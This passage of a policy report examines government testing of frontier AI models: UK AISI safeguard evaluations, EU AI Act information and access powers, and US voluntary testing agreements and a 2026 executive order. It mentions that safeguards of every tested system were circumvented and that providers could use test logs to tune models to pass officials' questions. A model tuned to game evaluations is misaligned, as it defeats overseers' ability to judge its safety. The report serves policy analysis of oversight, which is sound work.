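UK AISI published more results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines them to show general trends and does not set out to compare named models or developers. The institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of another model released six months earlier. The institute did not name either model. It also found that the strength of safeguards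 varied hugely between developers, but a business choosing a model cannot act on this because the report does not show whose safeguards were stronger.

Parliament also failed to get details when it asked about access. On 2 January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has been able to obtain. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

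Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a list of models under test could reveal a company's launch plans. But the question was about models that were already public, and OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves described government tests of named products four months earlier. The refusal protected any company that had not cooperated as much as those that had. It also meant not using the penalty that the House of Commons committee had proposed in 2024, which was to name companies that refused access.

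### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objections and the later record

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued against voluntary testing in May 2024, before most of this work took place. Some of its objections were about access, but others would apply however much access a company gave.

A developer may change a model after the government has tested it, and even small changes can alter its behaviour or override a safety feature. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" risk, but it can arise without bad faith. In the o1 test, the testers had an early version with technical faults and incomplete protections, and they made no claims about any other version. The 2025 work reduced the problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, because testers saw successive versions and could return after release. The public still cannot check whether the version on sale is the one the government tested.

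The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that testing a model in a laboratory reveals little about the safety of the products that other companies build on it. In 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's own system as a whole, including the filters and the product around the model, and found weaknesses that tests of the model alone would probably have missed. But a hospital or bank that adapts the model for its own use creates a different system, and evaluators did not examine any such system in these exercises.

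A follow-up study in July 2024 drew on published research and interviews with developers, academics and testers. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported the study's conclusions that tests are useful but cannot establish safety alone, and that developers could game them. UK AISI took a similar view in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, judging the science of evaluation too young to certify a system as safe. It saw its tests as an independent check on companies' claims and a way to warn governments early.

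The most fundamental objection was that the evaluators could not block a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that AI testing would be meaningful only if a public body had that power, just as a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug. Neither evaluator gained this power in 2025, so nothing that happened that year answers the objection. But the tests were not meaningless, because they led two large developers to repair their safeguards.

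The evaluators and the companies made a good case that cooperation deepens with time. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can go further than a single test before launch, and Anthropic found that testers who knew its systems well uncovered more complex weaknesses. Beaumont thought developers kept coming back because the institute's tests were rigorous and grounded in real risks. The access OpenAI and Anthropic gave supports the argument, since it expanded from short tests in 2024 to internal documents and model versions with reduced safeguards in 2025. No comparable public account exists for xAI or Meta, so the argument may hold only for companies that already wanted to cooperate.

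Developers could also withdraw deeper access. Later in 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI before release and limited the model to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find problems after release, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model.

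### Who decided what to test, when and with what result

UK AISI chose which models it wanted to test, but it could test unreleased ones only if their developers agreed. It looked for systems likely to match or beat the best available, using training compute as a rough guide. The government decided which risks AISI would study. When it narrowed AISI's work to security in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that this risked neglecting "a whole range of harms", including bias and discrimination. A law compelling access would not have settled that disagreement, because ministers would still have set AISI's priorities.

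Companies largely controlled how long evaluators had, since they set the launch date and decided when to hand over a model. UK AISI planned its tests in three tiers. Quick automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report. Standard tests, which involve some manual work, take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests can take several weeks. An alarming result in one tier is supposed to trigger the next, which works only if the developer will wait. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month that it praised sustained collaboration with government testers. By the institute's timetable, that was long enough to run the quick tests but not to fully investigate anything they found.

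It is less clear who approved publication. UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024, and Narayan gave both commercial and security reasons for silence in 2026. The government has not explained whether a company can veto a finding, ask for changes or only comment on a draft. The companies made the safeguard work public on the same day, and the evaluators added short statements of support. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the evaluators could have published a critical account on their own.

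Outsiders also cannot tell whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings helped companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of a decision that changed. Anthropic learned in October 2024 that testers could get round Claude's safeguards, and released the model that month. It may have made changes first, or judged the model too weak for the flaw to matter much. In 2025 OpenAI strengthened its protections while UK AISI was testing them, and released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. Neither company has published a dated list of what the testers reported before each launch and which problems were still unresolved at launch.

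## 2024 to July 2026: the EU's powers to demand information and test models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before the US centre announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Act, any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe must keep certain records, give them to the European Commission on request, and let officials test the model if the records are not enough.

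Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The models that the US centre and UK AISI tested in late 2024 belong to this group.

The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The Act gives some powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office". This makes little difference in practice, because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

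### The records a provider must keep

Under Article 53 of the amended Act, a provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Providers must also tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

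Providers of free and open-source models whose weights and design are public do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a March 2025 Q&A, explains how a model enters this class. The main test is whether training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Commission thought would cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has an equivalent impact, for example because it has very many users. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the EU meant it to capture the most advanced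 models already available.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces alongside the Act's definitions:

- They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including attacks designed to expose its weaknesses, and document those attacks.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
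- They must protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against cyberattack.

The first of these duties goes further than Biden's reporting system, which at first covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. Under the AI Act, a provider that tells the AI Office it has run no tests on a model with systemic risk is admitting a breach. The provider still designs the tests and writes up the results, and the Act's standard for the methods, "state of the art", leaves room for argument about whether a particular test was good enough.

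### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act.

Suppose again that a provider has tested whether its model can help someone break into a computer network. The test report is part of the documentation, so the Commission can ask for it. If the report contains only a score, officials could use the wider power to ask for transcripts, the number of attempts, or the software the testers gave the model, but they would have to explain why they needed this to judge compliance. The wording does not give them a general right to study AI, so if they wanted to follow trends in what models can do, as UK AISI does, they would have to connect their questions to one of the provider's duties. The scope of the wider power came into dispute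 after the Commission sent its first requests later in 2026.

A request must include its legal basis and purpose, a description of the information requested, a deadline, and a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the number of days, so the Commission can allow less time for a single document than for a large set of records. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

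The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request, but the provider cannot insist on one. The dialogue lets officials find out what records exist, which should help them write a request that the provider cannot answer too narrowly.

Article 91 applies only to a model's provider and the provider's representative, so the Commission cannot use it to demand logs from a bank that uses the model. The bank could still share them voluntarily. Businesses that build their own AI systems on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider.

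### When officials can test the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU from a model in the systemic-risk class.

The first ground allows officials to test a model only after they have requested documents. It is less clear whether they can test it if the documents are complete but possibly false. A provider might argue that the information is sufficient because it has answered every question. The Commission might reply that it cannot assess compliance from claims it cannot check. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, since a provider could otherwise escape a test by writing a thorough but false report. For a model with systemic risk, officials may be able to avoid this argument by relying on the second ground,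 which does not require them to request documents first.

Either way, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Board gives an opinion but has no veto. Consulting it still takes time, which matters if officials think a model already in use is dangerous.

The Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and they must set out the facts and their reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission can use its powers to look into the matter. It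 does not have to act on an alert and can begin an evaluation without one.

Panel members who need information from the provider to reach a view must ask the Commission to request it, because they have no power to do so themselves. They must justify the request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for their work.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline. Here too the office may start with a structured dialogue, in which it can ask about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This could be useful even if the company offers no new documents, because officials who learn how it tested its model can choose tests that it left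 out.

### Measures after an investigation

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission can also ask the provider to take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying document is therefore not enough, and officials must first evaluate the model. The Act sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, only the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing one of these harsher measures would probably argue that they require at least as much evidence as the milder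 one.

Before requesting a measure, the office can again begin a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. Providers could then be penalized for breaking the kind of promise that companies made to the White House in 2023.

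### The fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider, intentionally or through negligence, did any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
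- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The cap is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the two are equal when turnover is €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the cap is €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 5% of its turnover.

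Christoph gives a lower cap, of 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 lists those refusals alongside breaches of the Act's other duties and sets the same maximum fine for all of them. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, a 1% cap would be €400 million instead of €1.2 billion.

These are the maximum fines, and the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of what the provider did, so sending a form a week late should draw a smaller fine than refusing for a year to hand over test results. If a company sends an outdated test report because nobody checked the file, the Commission can fine it for negligence without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

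Article 101 applies only to the provider, so an executive who decided to withhold a report would not be fined personally under it. The American law behind Biden's reporting system, by contrast, allowed prison sentences for individuals.

The Commission also seems to lack the power to impose a daily penalty on model providers that refuse to answer. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to answer soon, whereas a fine may come years after the refusal. The prospect of a larger fine for a longer infringement partly makes up for this.

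### What access to a model can include

Article 92 left the practical arrangements for evaluations to the Commission. The Commission opened draft rules for feedback from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

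Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the deadline. Access may include:

- an API or internal access;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model;
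- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The last item lets officials ask for whatever the staff have without naming each tool. This is especially useful to an evaluator, because outsiders often do not know what tools a company has for examining its own models. The list is open-ended, so officials could also ask for something that no employee has.

The regulation probably covers versions with reduced safeguards, though it does not name them. Providers must keep access free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". In a test of whether a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, such constraints include a filter that blocks every question about chemical weapons and a system that bans the tester's account after ten suspicious prompts. OpenAI turned off such bans for government testers in 2025 because it wanted their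 help, and the Commission could now require it to do so. If officials had the weights, they could also remove the safeguards themselves.

The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. If a provider granted full access but allowed only one prompt a minute, evaluators could not run thousands of test questions in a reasonable time.

#### Turning off the provider's logs

A company that hosts a test can usually record every prompt the tester sends. It could use these records to learn what officials suspect and to train the model to do well on the same questions next time. The Commission may therefore require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

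The draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version keeps only the power to have them disabled. Companies have a legitimate reason to want logs, which help detect someone copying the weights or misusing a model without safeguards. A provider could use the words "to the extent necessary" to argue that some security logs should stay on.

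Turning off the logs does not prove that the model on the test server is the one customers use. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help officials check, since they might be able to compare the files on the test server with those that serve the public. The comparison would take considerable expertise, and officials would have to ask for infrastructure access in the access decision.

#### Outside experts

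The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It may choose them through a public call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel.

When judging an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider factors including shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for it. It must also consider contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

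This could rule out some of the best-qualified people. Many organisations that know how to test advanced models learned by working with the companies that build them, and Christoph says there are few qualified independent evaluators. The regulation requires the Commission to consider recent contracts but does not automatically disqualify anyone who has had one. But if the Commission appoints a firm that recently worked for a competitor, the provider under investigation will have an obvious reason to object.

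Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security throughout their work on the evaluation. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the security arrangements they have or can use. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objections clearly prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. It may also do so if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or their security fails. The provider has no right to choose a replacement.

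### From a request to a fine

The Commission can request documents and test a model before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at this stage, including keeping a model off the market. To order them, it needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

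An interim order is the quickest strong measure available, but it may be open to challenge because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that the EU's legislators asked the Commission to write procedures and safeguards, and that the Commission gave itself a new power in doing so. The Commission could point out that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only lets it act sooner.

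Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives after the deadline.

The provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the whole file unredacted if they agree not to share the contents, even with their client. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

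Several rules deal with late, partial or wrong answers:

- A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.
- If a file is unusable or contains malware, or if its electronic signature fails, the Commission treats it as not received. It must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.
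- If the Commission closes a case because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, it can reopen it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from its end. A new request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The period pauses while the EU's Court of Justice considers a challenge to the Commission's decision. These long periods help when a false statement comes to light only when a model causes harm, but they also mean a fine could concern a model nobody uses any more.

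A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it and can therefore cancel, reduce or increase it. Proportionality also limits the Commission when it requests access, because the access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. If the Commission could answer its question with a simple test through an API, it would find it hard to justify demanding the weights.

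### Models that are not yet on the market

UK AISI and the US centre have often tested models before release with the developer's agreement. The Commission's power to compel pre-release testing is much less certain.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that a company places on the EU market.

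But some duties start earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will, which could be before training ends. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. In its questions and answers, the Commission treats these as duties for models that a company intends to place on the market, and says it expects discussions with providers to begin early in development.

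A company that received a formal demand for an unreleased model could reply that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission could answer that some of the company's duties plainly do apply, and that it must be able to check whether the company has met them. Both arguments have support in the text. The Commission's argument is stronger for documents about the notification or the risk assessment than for access to the model, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and development activity. In either case, Articles 91 to 93 do not require a provider to submit a model for testing before release or to wait for approval.

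Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask about its development before release. The technical documentation has to cover training and testing, and the Commission treats all stages of a model's development as the same model. It could therefore demand the results of a test that the company ran six months before release, even if it could not have demanded them at the time. The Commission could use those results to investigate a bad decision, but it would get them too late to prevent it.

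#### Models for internal use

Developers sometimes use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes applies only if the process is not essential for providing a product or service to others, the process does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk.

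Since the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act may apply to a powerful model that a company uses only for its own work. This is far from certain, because a recital helps judges interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. A company that ran the model only at its American offices could also argue that it had placed nothing on the EU market. The Commission would have even more difficulty applying the Act to a model that a company offers only to customers outside Europe.

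### No right to enter a model provider's offices

Under Articles 91 to 93 and the July 2026 regulation, officials can demand access to the computers that host a model, but they cannot inspect a provider's premises to search the files and question the staff. The provider therefore decides which documents to send, and the Commission may not know that a report exists.

The AI Office does have this power over some AI *systems*, such as chatbots and other products built on a model. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026, put the office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The office's new powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial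 Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

When it investigates one of these systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. Officials must get a judge's permission where national law requires it. The office can also order a company to preserve documents. It can charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates, or up to about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion.

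The new powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, so the Commission's AI Office would need a reason connected to those rules to inspect a chatbot, even if it also wanted to learn about the model behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic both make products from their own models, and those products could come under the rules. Many of the rules are not yet in force, because the same amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

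If officials found evidence about a model during a proper inspection of a system, they could perhaps use it. The amended Act allows them to use such information only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. A provider might still object that the office had bypassed the limits of Articles 91 and 92. The inspection power also covers only premises in the EU, and American developers are likely to keep many of their important records in the United States.

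### What changes when a provider signs the code of practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed.

Signatories agree to complete a standard documentation form for each model. If a model has systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a report by the time they release the model, describing the risks they assessed, the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose. The office therefore gets a detailed account at about the time it is most useful, without having to request it under Article 91.

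The code also requires providers to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. A provider can skip this test if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days for testing. Because the provider chooses them and reports on their work, their tests give the AI Office weaker evidence than tests by experts it has appointed itself.

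Providers that sign and follow the code will have a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Christoph, citing the Commission's guidelines, adds that signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their methods more fully. Under Article 53, a provider that does not follow the code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

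The Commission can still request information from a company that has signed the code, test its model and fine it. Signing does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act, and the 2026 amendments removed a procedure for formally approving the code because its legal effect was limited. Breaking a promise in the code is not among the offences listed in Article 101, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the Act.

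The Commission risks missing broken promises if it supervises signatories more lightly, because officials who send a company fewer questions will have fewer chances to discover that it has not done what it signed up to do. Meta, which did not sign, may have to provide more evidence about its models than a signatory whose models are equally dangerous.

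## 2025 to August 2026: the US renegotiates and expands its voluntary agreements

After President Trump revoked the compulsory reporting requirement in January 2025, the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were the US government's main means of access to unreleased models. No statute set the US centre's mission, so the new administration could change it and the agreements without going to Congress.

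### A new mission and renegotiated memoranda

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the centre's June 2025 name change as a move away from regulation, according to Tom's Hardware. He also made the centre the AI industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. The AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, also asks the centre to improve the science of measuring AI models and to publish guidance that federal agencies can use to run their own tests, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

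The centre renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda to fit Lutnick's directives and the plan. NIST disclosed this in one sentence of its 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It did not give the date of the new terms, the clauses that changed or the text of either version.

Outsiders can only compare NIST's descriptions of the agreements. In 2024 it described the memoranda as agreements on safety research, including ways to reduce risks. In 2026 it described national security testing, and one stated aim was to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". The 2024 announcement included a plan to work with UK AISI on feedback to the companies, but the 2026 announcement does not mention UK AISI. Press releases are weak evidence of what the agreements contain, however, and the US and UK governments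 were still testing Anthropic's safeguards in the weeks before a launch in June 2026.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

NIST announced three new agreements the same day, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer of frontier models now took part. That depends on whether Meta and Amazon count as major developers, because NIST did not name either company.

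The agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release. NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the centre often gets the kind of access it needs to measure what a model can do. The statement describes a common practice rather than an obligation, and a developer could presumably supply only versions with safeguards intact without breaching any term that NIST has published.

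The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret details about real weapons that they cannot type into a company's ordinary server. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the centre's taskforce.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Like UK AISI, NIST did not give separate figures for tests before and after release. The evaluations of unreleased models are better evidence of cooperation, because the centre could only have got those models from their developers.

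NIST again published no notice period, no list of records the centre may read and no consequence for refusing. It did say the drafters had left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. Flexible wording lets both sides add a new kind of test without renegotiating, but makes it harder to show that a company has failed to meet its commitments.

### From a 90-day draft to Executive Order 14409

The administration's interest in testing had grown after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. By early May, officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

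On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on a draft executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a voluntary framework under which intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models before release. Trump was due to sign the order within days but postponed it because he worried it might stifle innovation. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

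The draft order had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The signed order cut this to 30 days. Both versions were voluntary, so if the companies' lobbying changed Trump's mind, it only shortened a review they could already decline.

#### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

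1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead work on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation.
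3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Just Security pointed out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners' early access lasts and what happens to the government's access after the 30 days. Officials might therefore have access to a model for much longer than 30 days before its public release, or they might lose access when the first outside users get it.

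Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the order's wording. The full period contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough for the first two of UK AISI's three tiers of testing, but perhaps not for the third. The 90 days in the draft would have left time to investigate an alarming result and test a fix.

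The designation depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The US centre could still test such a model under its own agreements, which cover national security risks more broadly. NIST has only a consulting role under section 3, and the order does not name the centre.

The order does not require developers to hand over internal test records or to answer questions truthfully. The Congressional Research Service expected that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. It also said gaps could arise if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

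#### The clause against licensing

Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance means official approval before release. An agency could not use section 3 to order a company to submit a model or wait for permission.

The clause limits only its own section, so officials keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

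Lawyers and researchers saw the order as a possible step towards compulsory review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the clause rules out an AI equivalent of the medicines regulator, while the benchmark provides the measuring tool that a future mandatory system would need. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, also suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

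### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House briefed selected companies the next day. The order classifies the benchmark, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it, so the White House could choose to keep it private.

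What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these terms:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- During the review, employees' access to a model is limited, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it.
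- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That would avoid a repeat of 2024, when testers evaluated an early version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble using tools. But a company that submits a nearly finished model has less time to fix what the testers find.

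Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall the copies, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones, which a company can withdraw or fix.

Even the companies that saw the framework may not know exactly what it contains. They had sent back changes to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory. If a company and an official later disagree about whether the company submitted a model late or left out something requested in the framework, the company may not be able to consult the document, although the official can.

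Outsiders are worse placed to check compliance. If a company announced that it had followed the framework, a journalist or a member of Congress would have no text to check the claim against. They could not tell whether the framework covered a particular model, when access was due, or whether a partial submission counted. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies that were not briefed might not opt in because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

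The secrecy drew objections from groups that usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. By September, a coalition of left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

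The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers on 6 October. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the leading models it tests.

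#### Less to read from the US centre

The centre itself may also be publishing less. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models, according to Gizmodo. On 30 June Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the reported instruction and urged them to let the centre publish its research where possible, according to Senator Budd's office (2026).

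Because the centre published its 2024 tests, readers could find inconsistencies in them, such as two different figures for o1's cyber results. Tests whose results stay inside government may still improve a model, but nobody outside can check the testers' work.

By November, White House officials had asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of the president's offices. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported concerns about the centre's independence. No statute prevented the informal reporting, just as none had prevented the change to the centre's mission.

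### One agency sets the standard and applies it

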